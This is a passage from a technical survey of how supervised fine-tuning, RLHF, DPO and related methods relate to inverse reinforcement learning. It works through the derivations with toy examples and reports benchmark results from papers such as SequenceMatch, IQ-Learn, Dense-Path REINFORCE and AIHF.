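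Much work on RLHF simplifies further and treats the whole response as a single action. The prompt is then the only state, the episode ends after one step, and the occupancy of a response is its probability given the prompt. This description has no later state in which an error could compound, but the model behaves the same under either description, and errors in a long response can still build up token by token. The token-level description is useful because it lets a training method penalise the wrong digit in a calculation without penalising the rest of the solution.

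### A backspace key

When a language model writes a token that no demonstrator would write, it enters a state its training data doesn't cover, as a driving policy trained by behavioral cloning can after a wrong turn. The driving policy can turn around, but the language model's bad token remains part of every later state, even if the model then writes "no, that's wrong".

Cundy and Ermon added a backspace action that deletes the last token, so the model can undo a mistake. The same text can then occur at several points in an episode, so occupancies are no longer simply the probabilities of prefixes. Human text contains no backspaces, so they added some by occasionally inserting a random token into a training text, followed by a backspace and the original continuation. They also replaced the SFT loss with one based on the χ² divergence, which averages the squared deviation of a probability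 ratio from 1. Their version compares the data with an equal mixture of the data and the model's own output, so the model also gets a training signal on text that no demonstrator wrote.

SequenceMatch fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on web text and had it continue 256-token openings. On MAUVE, a score between 0 and 1 for how closely generated text resembles human text as a whole, SequenceMatch reached 0.91 and SFT 0.85. Adding the backspace key but keeping the ordinary loss gave 0.84, so the key alone did not help. Another loss, which penalises repetition, reached 0.89, within the error bars of SequenceMatch. SequenceMatch was slightly worse than SFT at predicting the next token of real text, as expected, since SFT trains for that.

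Cundy and Ermon tested recovery more directly with arithmetic. They trained a model on 5,000 addition and subtraction problems in various number bases, then started its answers to four test problems with wrong digits. The model deleted the wrong digits every time and reached the right answer in three cases. The version trained with the χ² divergence solved 85–90% of test problems, while a version with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which GAIL uses, solved only 60% and had frequent gradient spikes. On texts of 1,024 tokens, the method's average training step took more than five times as long as an SFT step, partly because the model has to generate text during training.

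### From inverse reinforcement learning to the SFT loss

SequenceMatch adapts a method from control. GAIL trains a policy and a discriminator against each other, which is often unstable. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, found a way to train a single function that contains both the policy and the reward. The function is Q(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s plus everything the best policy can expect to collect afterwards, counting entropy as a bonus. Three formulas unpack it:

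V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a),

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)),

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′).

V(s) is the largest sum of reward and entropy that any policy can collect from state s onwards. The second formula gives the policy that collects it. This policy is a *softmax*, the operation that turns a language model's *logits* (its raw scores for each possible next token) into probabilities. The third formula recovers the reward by subtracting the value of the next state s′. Every Q-function corresponds to one reward and the best policy for it, so a search over Q-functions can replace the adversarial training of two networks.

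Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, proved that on text one version of this search is SFT. The version has no discounting (γ = 1) and no penalty on the reward. The proof takes a few lines. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward that makes the expert's total compare as well as possible with the best total of reward and entropy that any policy could achieve. From the starting state s₀ that best total is V(s₀), so the quantity to maximise is the expert's average of

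r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … − V(s₀).

For a response of two tokens, substituting the third formula for each reward gives

Q(s₀, a₀) − V(s₁) + Q(s₁, a₁) − V(s₂) − V(s₀).

V(s₂) is zero because nothing follows the end of the response. The remaining terms regroup into

[Q(s₀, a₀) − V(s₀)] + [Q(s₁, a₁) − V(s₁)].

By the second formula, each bracket is the log-probability of a token, so the brackets sum to the log-probability of the response. Maximising the average of this sum over the demonstrations is SFT. Longer responses work the same way, because each −V(s) pairs with the Q-value of the token written in the same state. Cundy and Ermon had found much the same simplification two years earlier, in the limiting case that gives the weighted SFT loss.

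Leaving the reward unpenalised corresponds to using a constant regulariser, which Ho and Ermon considered unworkable with a finite dataset. In theory SFT has the same defect, because a model that simply reproduces the dataset would score perfectly. In practice, pretraining, the limits of the network and a short training run prevent this, but the equivalence does not account for any of them.

### What the logits contain

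If SFT fits a Q-function, then the logits are Q-values, and the third formula assigns a reward to every token. But SFT does not determine the logits completely. Adding the same number to every logit in one state leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes that state's V, and therefore the rewards.

In the two-token language, the logarithms of the expert's probabilities are one set of logits that fits perfectly. With these logits, V is zero in every state, and the two tokens of AA get rewards of log 0.8 ≈ −0.22 and log 0.625 ≈ −0.47. Adding 5 to both logits that follow the first A leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged, but the rewards become −5.22 and +4.53. In both cases they add up to −0.69, the logarithm of AA's probability. This arbitrary offset is a case of the reward shaping that Fu and colleagues tried to separate out in control tasks. A trained network has particular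 offsets, but the training objective does not favor them over others. The total reward for a response is more trustworthy, and can rank two answers to the same prompt, because it equals the response's log-probability plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

Now let a new policy π learn from that total, starting with the entropy bonus included as in Ho and Ermon's theorem. Apart from the constant, its expected reward plus entropy is

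E_π[log π_SFT(y)] − E_π[log π(y)] = −KL(π ‖ π_SFT),

where y is a complete response. This is never above zero, and it reaches zero only when π is the SFT model. Reinforcement learning therefore hands back the model that supplied the reward. The theorem predicts as much, because SFT has already done the matching.

Weakening the entropy bonus does change the result. If the bonus has weight λ, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_SFT(y)^(1/λ). At λ = 0.5, the share of AA rises from 50% to 66%, while AB falls from 30% to 24% and BA from 20% to 11%. With no bonus, the policy always writes AA. This resembles sampling at a low temperature, applied to whole responses instead of single tokens. It can improve results when a model's most likely answer is better than its typical one, but the reward contributes no new information about what people want, so any other gain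 must come from something added to the reward.

### Rewarding the second half of fine-tuning

Li, Vu and colleagues did add something. Their method, Dense-Path REINFORCE, saves a copy of the model halfway through SFT and rewards each token by

log π_SFT(a | s) − log π_half(a | s).

A token earns a positive reward if the second half of training made it more likely. If the halfway model wrote AA 40% of the time, AB 30% and BA 30%, the three responses would earn 0.22, 0 and −0.41, and reinforcement learning would push the model further in the direction it was already moving. The name refers to the dense reward, given at every token, and to REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. REINFORCE makes each token more or less likely according to the rewards from that point to the end of the response.

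They gave a second reason for subtracting the halfway model. Log-probabilities are never positive, so every extra token tends to lower the total, and a policy trained on the SFT log-probabilities alone learns to stop early. The halfway model's log-probabilities have a similar bias, so subtracting them cancels most of it.

The experiments used four pretrained models and 100,000 prompt-response pairs from Open-Orca, a public dataset whose responses come mostly from stronger language models. Reinforcement learning reused the prompts. The table gives win rates against the SFT model on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, with GPT-4o as the judge, so 50% means no improvement. Two of the rival methods in the table, SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) and GSIL (a form of self-imitation), also learn from demonstrations and the model's own responses.

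| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 53.3 | 51.4 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
| GSIL | 56.7 | 53.3 | 54.8 | 57.1 |
| Same reward, paid only at the end | 60.3 | 54.6 | 49.8 | 58.0 |
| Dense-Path REINFORCE | 62.5 | 55.2 | 60.7 | 58.9 |
| SFT log-probabilities alone | 46.4 | 44.9 | 40.3 | 48.1 |

On two easier sets of prompts, Dense-Path REINFORCE won 57% to 67% of comparisons. On MT-Bench, which grades conversations from 1 to 10, it scored 0.2 to 0.5 points higher than the SFT model. Giving the reward token by token helped Mistral a great deal, but the other three models gained only 0.6 to 2.2 points on Arena-Hard over the version that gave the reward at the end.

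The last row is the most informative because it uses the reward that, according to the equivalence, SFT has learned. It won between 40% and 51% of comparisons across all three sets of prompts. The improvement over SFT seems to depend on the halfway model, which plays no part in the equivalence. This model worked best when it was saved about halfway through training. An earlier copy made the rewards noisy, and a later one left too little difference to learn from.

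One other result complicates this reading. A variant that puts the value terms V(s) − V(s′) back into the reward won between 52% and 64%. The formula given for it omits the halfway model and should rank responses to the same prompt the same way as the log-probabilities alone. Either the variant did keep the halfway model, as one would expect in a test that removes one component at a time, or the difference comes from training noise and from the value the network assigns to a finished response, which the theory sets to zero.

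The experiment also constrained the policy very little, with a KL penalty weight of only 0.00001. An exactly optimal policy would therefore almost always give the response whose probability had risen most, however strange it was. The good results must be partly due to training stopping well short of that optimum.

Li, Vu and colleagues give two guarantees, but neither helps much here. The first limits the error in the reward to a multiple of the error in the policy, but it requires a strongly convex penalty on the reward, and the equivalence with SFT holds only without a penalty. Under the second, a policy that improves on the recovered reward improves on the true reward by at least that gain minus twice the response length times the largest error on any token. For a 500-token response and an error of only 0.01, the amount subtracted is 10. Their worked example is more encouraging. They took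 a correct solution to a problem about overtime pay at 1.2 times the normal rate and changed the multiplier to 2.2. The wrong digit received a low reward, while most other tokens kept theirs.

### A reward model for free?

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Generalist Reward Models*. They apply the same mathematics to any model trained by next-token prediction, including pretrained ones, and call the result the *endogenous reward*. They argue that this reward could make the separate reward-modelling stage of RLHF obsolete.

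Their proof that this reward ranks responses well assumes that the people who wrote the training text were nearly optimal, in the maximum-entropy sense that the probability of a response grows exponentially with its true reward. This is a reasonable idealisation for carefully written answers, but it is much harder to accept for web text, where a response can be common because it is short, conventional or a popular mistake. Li, Xu and colleagues observe that a response gets a higher reward if it is common in the training data, and warn that a model trained on its own reward could amplify its biases and give high rewards to false or harmful statements.

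They tested the ranking on RM-Bench, which asks a reward model to pick the better of two responses. The endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 70.2% of the time on average. The best of four purpose-trained reward models scored 70.1%, and the best alternative that needed no training, which asks the same language model whether an answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes", scored 64.6%. The average conceals large differences:

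| | Chat | Safety | Maths | Code | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 91.2 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 49.4 |
| Best trained reward model (by average) | 69.5 | 95.7 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 46.6 |
| Probability of "Yes" | 60.1 | 86.4 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 57.8 |

The endogenous reward did no better than chance on the hard pairs and did best on chat and safety. The choice of model matters in those two categories because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been through preference training, which teaches a model to make preferred responses more likely. Its probabilities therefore reflect human preferences that it did not learn from next-token prediction, and the test cannot show how much of the 70.2% a purely pretrained model would achieve.

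The reward responds to instructions, as a language model's probabilities should. With a system prompt asking for academic preferences, it ranked the preferred response higher in 77% of academic comparisons and 53% of entertainment comparisons. With a prompt asking for entertainment preferences, it did so in 30% of academic comparisons and 72% of entertainment comparisons.

Li, Xu and colleagues also prove that reinforcement learning on this reward improves the worst-case guarantee. The bound on the shortfall from the expert grows with the square of the response length for the original model, but only in proportion to the length after reinforcement learning. Both are upper bounds, so they don't establish that the second model is better in a given case. They also drop the entropy bonus during optimisation in the proof, so the resulting policy always chooses the response with the highest reward.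 In the two-token language, the expert's responses earn −1.03 on average under the log-probability reward and AA earns −0.69, so a policy that always writes AA scores higher than the expert by giving up all variety. Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a second round achieves nothing, because the new policy is already optimal for its own reward.

Li, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own endogenous reward, which raised its average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0% to 38.8%. The largest gain was on Minerva, from 12.1% to 22.8%, and the smallest was on the AIME 2024 competition problems, from 19.0% to 20.4%. In the example they print, the original model drifts into nonsense and computer code partway through a solution, while the trained model stays on topic. Concentrating probability on the most likely responses would produce this kind of change. They compared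 the two models only at a sampling temperature of 0.6, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain the original model would have achieved at a lower temperature.

The result for mathematics is compatible with the failure of plain log-probabilities in the Dense-Path experiments. A mathematical problem has one right answer that many lines of reasoning can reach, so a model's most probable solution is often its best. But for an open-ended request, the most probable response may simply be a short one.

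### Adding a temporal-difference term

Both 2025 papers take a model that SFT has finished training and look for a reward in it. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the training itself. In the first large test of IQ-Learn on language models with a fixed dataset, this Google DeepMind team kept the penalty on the reward that the equivalence with SFT removes. With the χ² divergence, the loss for each demonstrated token becomes

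−log π(a | s) + λ[log π(a | s) + V(s) − γV(s′)]².

The first term is the SFT loss, and it is the only term left when λ is zero. The expression in square brackets is the reward that IQ-Learn infers for the token, so the second term discourages large rewards. The second term is a *temporal-difference* term, which means it compares the values of successive states. It links the probability of a token to the logits at the next position, which the SFT loss does not do.

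The new term also restricts the arbitrary offsets in the logits. In the earlier example, the squared rewards for the two tokens of AA add up to 0.27 with the plain log-probabilities and to about 48 after the shift of 5. The SFT loss is the same in both cases, whereas the new loss is much lower in the first. Wulfmeier and colleagues note that these offsets can make the values implied by a model's initial logits arbitrarily inaccurate, though they found that training worked without special treatment.

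They fine-tuned T5 models of 250 million to 3 billion parameters on news summaries and school mathematics problems, and a small version of PaLM 2 on summaries, mathematics and 285 million English–German sentence pairs. On T5, IQ-Learn gave small gains in quality and a clearer gain in diversity, measured by the overlap among a model's outputs. Adding an entropy bonus to SFT, the obvious alternative, sacrificed much more quality for diversity. On PaLM 2, IQ-Learn's advantage was greatest at low sampling temperatures, and SFT was as good or better over part of the temperature range.

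The size of the effect is clearest in translation. On the test set, SFT scored 32.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. Every positive λ tested gave a higher score, between 33.7 and 35.7, and the setting that did best on separate development data scored 34.6. On other tasks, the gains were larger when the dataset was small or the responses were long. On the smallest sets of news summaries, SFT overfit and got worse as training continued, while IQ-Learn did not. This fits the idea that the penalty supplies the regularisation that plain SFT lacks.

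An IQ-Learn update took 4% longer than an SFT update on the smallest T5 model and 31% longer on the largest. Generating text during training would have more than doubled the time of each update, and on the mathematics task it improved quality only slightly, though it did increase diversity. A toy problem may explain the small gain in quality. An agent had to cross a row of states, and 10% of its moves went wrong. When it could return from a wrong state, practice during training raised its success rate by over 11% compared with learning from flawless demonstrations alone. When it could not return, the difference was within the margin of error. Ordinary text generation resembles the second case because the model cannot go back and remove a mistake, which is the problem the backspace key was meant to solve.

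Wulfmeier and colleagues then had models generate a response for every prompt in a validation set, added up the inferred rewards and correlated the totals with a standard measure of quality for the task. For IQ-Learn they used a version that also trained on some of the model's own output.

| Task and measure | IQ-Learn with some generated text | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, ROUGE-1 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
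| Translation, BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| Mathematics, correct answer | 0.17 | −0.02 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the reward ranks the responses perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that it gives no information about their order. On this test, the reward in an SFT model's logits was no use for ranking responses. But the test is somewhat unfair to SFT, because it compares responses across different prompts, and an SFT model's reward includes an arbitrary constant that depends on the prompt. RM-Bench compares responses to the same prompt, so the constant cancels, which may partly explain why the endogenous reward did so much better there.

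Still, a general measure of quality would need a single scale that works across prompts, and the IQ-Learn reward came closer to one. Wulfmeier and colleagues found that it did so consistently on all three tasks only when training included generated text. Demonstrations contain only good responses, so a model trained on them alone never has to score a bad one.

Researchers have since built on this approach in several ways. *Language Model Distillation* (2025) uses inverse soft Q-learning to train one language model to imitate another. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) identifies the work by Cundy and Ermon and by Wulfmeier's team as the closest to its own, but uses a maximum-likelihood form of inverse reinforcement learning with a different objective. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of rewards for reasoning, describes a growing body of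 work that interprets SFT as reward learning. It lists near-optimal demonstrations among the assumptions of this interpretation.

*LC-ERD* (2026) builds a reasoning method on the endogenous reward and states the identity in its strongest form, that the logits of a trained model are the soft Q-function. The argument relies on SFT and inverse reinforcement learning having the same set of solutions. That set includes every choice of offsets, so this supports only the weaker claim that the logits are one of many Q-functions that fit the demonstrations equally well. When a method divides credit among reasoning steps, the result depends on which of these Q-functions the network happens to have.

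## Is learning from human preferences inverse reinforcement learning?

The reward implicit in an SFT model reflects only what the demonstrations made probable. RLHF adds evidence from human comparisons. As in classical IRL, it first infers a reward and then optimises it. The first step counts as IRL if the behaviour to be explained is the raters' choices, since the reward model is fitted to those. But nobody demonstrates the task itself, so Ho and Ermon's conclusion that the final policy matches an expert does not carry over.

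### A reward from comparisons

The logistic formula that reward models usually assume for comparisons is the *Bradley–Terry model*:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)).

A response whose reward is 1.1 higher than another's has about a 75% chance of being preferred, because e^1.1 is about 3 and odds of three to one are 75%. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where y⁺ is the response the rater chose and y⁻ the one the rater rejected. If raters choose one response over another in 75 of 100 comparisons, the loss is lowest when the reward gap is about 1.1. The loss depends only on this gap, so adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it.

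*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) traces the Bradley–Terry formula to older models of choice, which researchers first applied to perceptual judgements and travel decisions. In one of these models, a person perceives the reward of each option plus a random error and picks the option whose reward seems higher. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, this model gives the Bradley–Terry formula.

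The maximum-entropy IRL of Ziebart and colleagues uses the same idea, with the probability of a path growing exponentially with its reward. A demonstration is a noisy choice among all the responses the writer could have given, and a comparison is a noisy choice between two. Zeng and colleagues therefore treat the reward-modelling step of RLHF as a special case of IRL. The best argument for calling preference learning IRL is that both methods fit the reward that makes the observed human choices most probable.

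Learning from preferences reduces to IRL only under a further assumption about the reference model. IRL on text that starts from a reference model π_ref assumes that people choose a response y with probability proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β). If two responses have equal rewards but one is ten times as likely under π_ref, this rule predicts that people will choose it ten times as often. The Bradley–Terry model has no π_ref factor, so the two models agree only if π_ref gives both responses the same probability. Equal probability is reasonable for a rater who sees both responses on the screen, but it means that demonstrations and comparisons call for different assumptions about how people choose when rewards are equal.

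### The policy that RLHF aims for

The second step of RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

E_π[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

If π_ref gave every response the same probability, the penalty would amount to the entropy bonus in Ho and Ermon's definition of reinforcement learning. The best policy has an exact formula:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute the formula into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*.

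In the two-token language, suppose the reference model writes AA 50% of the time, AB 30% and BA 20%, and the reward model gives AB 1.1 and the others 0. With β = 1, the best policy multiplies AB's weight by 3 and rescales, giving 31% for AA, 56% for AB and 12% for BA. With β = 0.5, it multiplies AB's weight by 9, which raises AB's share to 79%. For real text, Z is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. RLHF therefore approaches π* by sampling responses and adjusting the policy, often with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a successor to the TRPO algorithm that GAIL used.

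### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. (Ermon is one of the authors, and also co-wrote the 2026 review by Zeng and colleagues.) They solved the formula for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

In the example with β = 1, the logarithm of the ratio is 0.63 for AB and −0.47 for the other two responses. Adding log Z = 0.47 gives back the original rewards of 1.1 and 0. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the troublesome Z cancels. Putting the remaining terms into the reward model's loss gives the loss of *direct preference optimisation* (DPO):

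−log σ(β log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))).

This is an ordinary supervised loss on a fixed set of comparisons. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs the current policy ranks incorrectly. Without this weighting, the model could degenerate.

The subtitle of the DPO paper calls the language model "secretly a reward model". The reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the trained policy and its reference, and the trained policy is the best policy for that reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues prove that every reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model has an equivalent of this form, differing only by an amount that depends on the prompt. But any two language models define such a reward, and it is zero everywhere at the start of training, so it reflects human preferences only to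 the extent that training on preference comparisons has shaped it.

In the original tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO. But the two methods share an optimum only in theory. Zeng and colleagues repeat a small example in which a reference model gives two responses 50% each and never gives a third, and raters always prefer the first to the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the second response has probability zero, even if most of the probability is on the third, which nobody has judged. The KL penalty in RLHF prevents this. In a comparison they cite, on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answer 42% of the time and the DPO model's 30%, with 28% ties.

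### A reward for each token

DPO treats the whole response as one action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived the same loss token by token, using the Q-function and value V that IQ-Learn also uses. As in the proof that SFT is a form of IRL, the values of the intermediate states cancel along the response. What remains is

total reward = V(s₀) + Σ β log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)).

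Both responses in a comparison start from the same prompt, so V(s₀) cancels too, and the DPO loss follows.

Each term of the sum equals r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s), the token's own reward plus the change in value from the state before the token to the state after it. This change in value is reward shaping, so comparisons of whole responses cannot separate it from the token's own reward. But the sum uses probabilities instead of raw logits, which removes the arbitrary offsets that affect token rewards read from an SFT model.

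Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues looked for evidence that these token scores are meaningful. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and turned the entry-level job into a management position. A DPO model trained only on whole-summary comparisons gave low scores to the wrong words and left the scores of most other words about the same. This is a single illustrative example, without a measurement of accuracy.

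If the log-probabilities of a DPO model contain a learned reward, searching for a more probable response should find a better one. A second, quantitative test tried this with *beam search*, which keeps several partial responses at once. On 256 held-out posts, five beams raised by 10–15% the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the human-preferred one. With more beams, the summaries became far too long and the win rate fell, as one would expect from a search that exploits errors in a learned reward.

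### Whose behaviour does the reward explain?

IRL, as usually defined, starts from behaviour that is optimal or nearly optimal for a task. Comparisons do not require good behaviour, because someone who cannot write a sonnet can still pick the better of two bad ones. That choice shows only which of the two is better. Sun and van der Schaar separate the categories for a similar reason. Their table of problem settings lists RLHF and DPO under preference-based reinforcement learning and gives IRL its own row, with a dataset of behaviour rather than preferences. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) takes a middle position, describing RLHF as closely related to IRL because both learn rewards.

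Raters also disagree, and a single reward cannot always represent their views. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three raters and three responses, which could be a formal, a friendly and a funny reply. The first rater ranks them funny, formal, friendly; the second ranks them friendly, funny, formal; and the third ranks them formal, friendly, funny. Each rater is consistent, but two out of three prefer formal to friendly, two prefer friendly to funny, and two prefer funny to formal. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each of these majorities requires a reward gap of 0.69, but the three gaps must add up to zero because the comparisons form a cycle. The best fit gives all three replies the same reward and predicts an even split in every comparison.

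Demonstrations would not reveal this conflict. If each rater wrote a favourite reply, the three styles would appear equally often, and equal rewards would fit those frequencies exactly. Under the maximum-entropy model, any set of response frequencies fits some reward, whereas comparisons can show that the model is wrong.

One alternative, *Nash learning from human feedback*, infers no reward, so it is not IRL in any sense. It trains a network to predict which of two responses people prefer, then looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. In the example, ignoring any KL penalty, that policy uses each style a third of the time. Zeng and colleagues report that the method won 59.8% of comparisons with an RLHF model on a summarisation task.

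The last objection concerns the second step. In GAIL, the reward is the same for every action once the learner matches the expert. In RLHF, the reward model stays fixed while the policy optimises it, and the developer chooses β, which controls how far the policy moves from the reference model. Suppose two responses are equally probable under the reference model and raters prefer one of them 75% of the time. With β = 1, the policy favours that response by the same three to one, but with β = 0.1, by about 60,000 to one. Most developers want a model that usually gives the better answer, so they have no reason to reproduce the raters' 75%.

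### Treating the preferred responses as the expert's

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, answer the last objection by naming a distribution for RLHF to match, that of the responses the raters chose. Their argument starts with a policy of the form π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)) / Z and fits it to the chosen responses as SFT would, by maximising their likelihood. For each chosen response, the loss is

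−r(y⁺) + log Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)).

Xiao and colleagues replace the sum over all possible responses with an average over the two responses in the comparison. Apart from a constant, the loss then becomes −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), the Bradley–Terry loss. The reinforcement-learning step trains an ordinary language model to match the fitted policy by minimising the reverse KL divergence. They conclude that RLHF with β = 1 imitates the chosen responses.

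However, the replacement changes the answer. Suppose half of a reference model's responses are good and half are bad, and raters prefer a good response to a bad one 90% of the time. In random pairs, a quarter contain two good responses, a quarter contain two bad ones, and half contain one of each. Good responses then make up 25% + 45% = 70% of those chosen, and a perfect imitator would match that rate. The Bradley–Terry model fits a reward gap of 2.2, and RLHF with β = 1 gives a good response 90% of the time. Matching the 70% rate would take a β of about 2.6. When both responses in each pair come from the reference model, a response can be at most twice as common among the chosen responses as in the reference model, but RLHF has no such limit.

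This is also relevant to why RLHF usually works better than SFT on the chosen responses. Xiao and colleagues hold that the two have the same optimum and differ because data and computing are limited, with SFT spreading probability widely and RLHF concentrating it on the best responses. In the example the optima differ, 70% against 90%, so part of RLHF's advantage would remain even with unlimited data.

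DPO's training curves also fit poorly with imitation. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show that if the reference model has already learned to reproduce the chosen responses, the average log-probability of those responses can only fall as the policy moves away from the reference model. In their summarisation experiment, which started from such a model, the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell while the gap between them widened.

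Xiao and colleagues regard this fall as a fault and propose *direct imitation learning* (DIL) to limit it. DIL estimates how much more common each response is among the chosen ones than under the reference model, and builds that estimate into the policy as DPO does with its reward. A standard version of its loss for each comparison is

−π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺) + ½ (π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))².

Xiao and colleagues use the rejected responses in place of samples from the reference model so that training makes those responses less likely, which goes beyond imitation. They also show that estimating the ratio another way yields DPO.

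Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on general preference data and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It scored 46.3% after SFT, 38.7% with DPO and 49.0% with DIL. On Mistral-7B, DIL also improved on SFT, from 28.1% to 32.2%, though a rival preference method reached 36.6%. When they trained a smaller model with DIL, GPT-4 preferred its output to the human-chosen response 60% of the time on summaries and 65% on dialogue. A model that exactly imitated the chosen responses would win about half of these comparisons, so DIL's higher win rates came from departing from imitation, although it was designed as an imitation method.

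### Learning from demonstrations and comparisons together

If demonstrations and comparisons are both noisy choices guided by one reward, a single reward model can learn from both. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, call this approach *Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback* (AIHF). It chooses the reward r that maximises

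w × (average log π_r(y) over demonstrations) + (average log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) over comparisons),

where π_r is the policy that maximises reward r minus the KL penalty, and w sets the weight of the demonstrations. The problem has two levels because every candidate reward has its own best policy, and the demonstrations judge the reward through that policy. If w is zero, the levels separate and the method becomes RLHF.

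The algorithm alternates between the levels, first improving the policy on the current reward and then updating the reward model. Each reward update uses a demonstration, a response from the policy and a human comparison. It raises the demonstration's score relative to the policy's response, as in the earlier IRL methods, and the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one. Li, Zeng and colleagues prove that over K rounds the average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. The method therefore approaches a point where small changes to the reward no longer help, though a better solution may exist elsewhere.

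The argument for joint training in AIHF rests on a small calculation. Suppose two responses are equally good and 100 demonstrations split evenly between them, but one response wins 6 of 10 comparisons by chance. AIHF pools the demonstrations and comparisons, and gives that response a probability of 56/110, or 51%. RLHF with β = 1 gives it 60%, because it applies the preference reward at full strength however few comparisons support it.

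Pooling is less attractive when experts and raters agree. If experts give one response 80% of the time and raters also prefer it 80% of the time, AIHF gives it a probability of 80%, while RLHF multiplies the odds and gives it 94%. The 80% is right for someone who wants to reproduce the experts' habits, but RLHF produces the better response more often.

The first language-model experiments used a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and 10,000 demonstrations, which were in fact chosen responses from a preference dataset. A separate reward model scored the results, and higher is better:

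| Method | 5,000 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| SFT and DPO losses added together | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| RLHF | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| AIHF | 1.17 | 1.19 |

Doubling the comparisons helped RLHF much more than AIHF, which suggests that the demonstrations were supplying much of AIHF's reward.

The advantage was smaller on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with about 208,000 demonstrations and 61,000 comparisons. Li, Zeng and colleagues could not run PPO at this size on their hardware, so they ranked the policy's own responses with the current reward model and updated the policy on them with DPO. Averaged over six benchmarks, the starting model scored 59.5%, DPO 63.2% and AIHF 64.8%. Training on the sum of the SFT and DPO losses, without the two-level algorithm, gave 64.3%, which was most of AIHF's gain over DPO.

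In their unified account of alignment, Zeng and colleagues ask why developers learn rewards from comparisons but not from demonstrations, and why they keep SFT and RLHF as separate stages. They answer the first question with a form of IRL that learns both a reward and a policy from demonstrations, and the second with AIHF, which adds the comparison loss to that IRL problem so that one stage replaces two. The review shares five of its nine authors with the 2024 paper and reprints that paper's test of reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a model scores the better of two responses higher. The AIHF reward model was right 72.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for one trained on comparisons alone. The gain came almost entirely from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%, while results on ordinary and difficult chat fell slightly. The reward implied by a DPO model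 averaged 51.2%, barely above chance, so a policy improved by preference training can still be poor at judging other models' answers.

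## When does training on a model's own outputs beat supervised fine-tuning?

Unlike SFT, which trains only on the expert's behaviour, GAIL trains on the learner's own. For a language model, this means generating text throughout training, which takes far more computation. The classical justification for this extra computation is that a cloned policy's errors compound, taking it into states that its demonstrations do not cover. Whether this argument holds for text depends largely on whether the student model can represent the expert's behaviour exactly (*realisability*). If it can, SFT does about as well as on-policy training. The evidence for on-policy training is better when the student is weaker than the expert, or when it learns from a limited set of comparisons, but the reasons in these cases have little to do with the length of the text.

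### The quadratic bound

Suppose a cloned policy makes errors on a fraction ε of steps while it is in states the expert visits. In the worst case, it never recovers from its first error and gets every later step wrong. Over T steps, the expected loss is then about εT²/2. With one error per 10,000 steps and a task of 1,000 steps, this policy loses about 50 steps on average, compared with 0.1 for a policy that recovers immediately.

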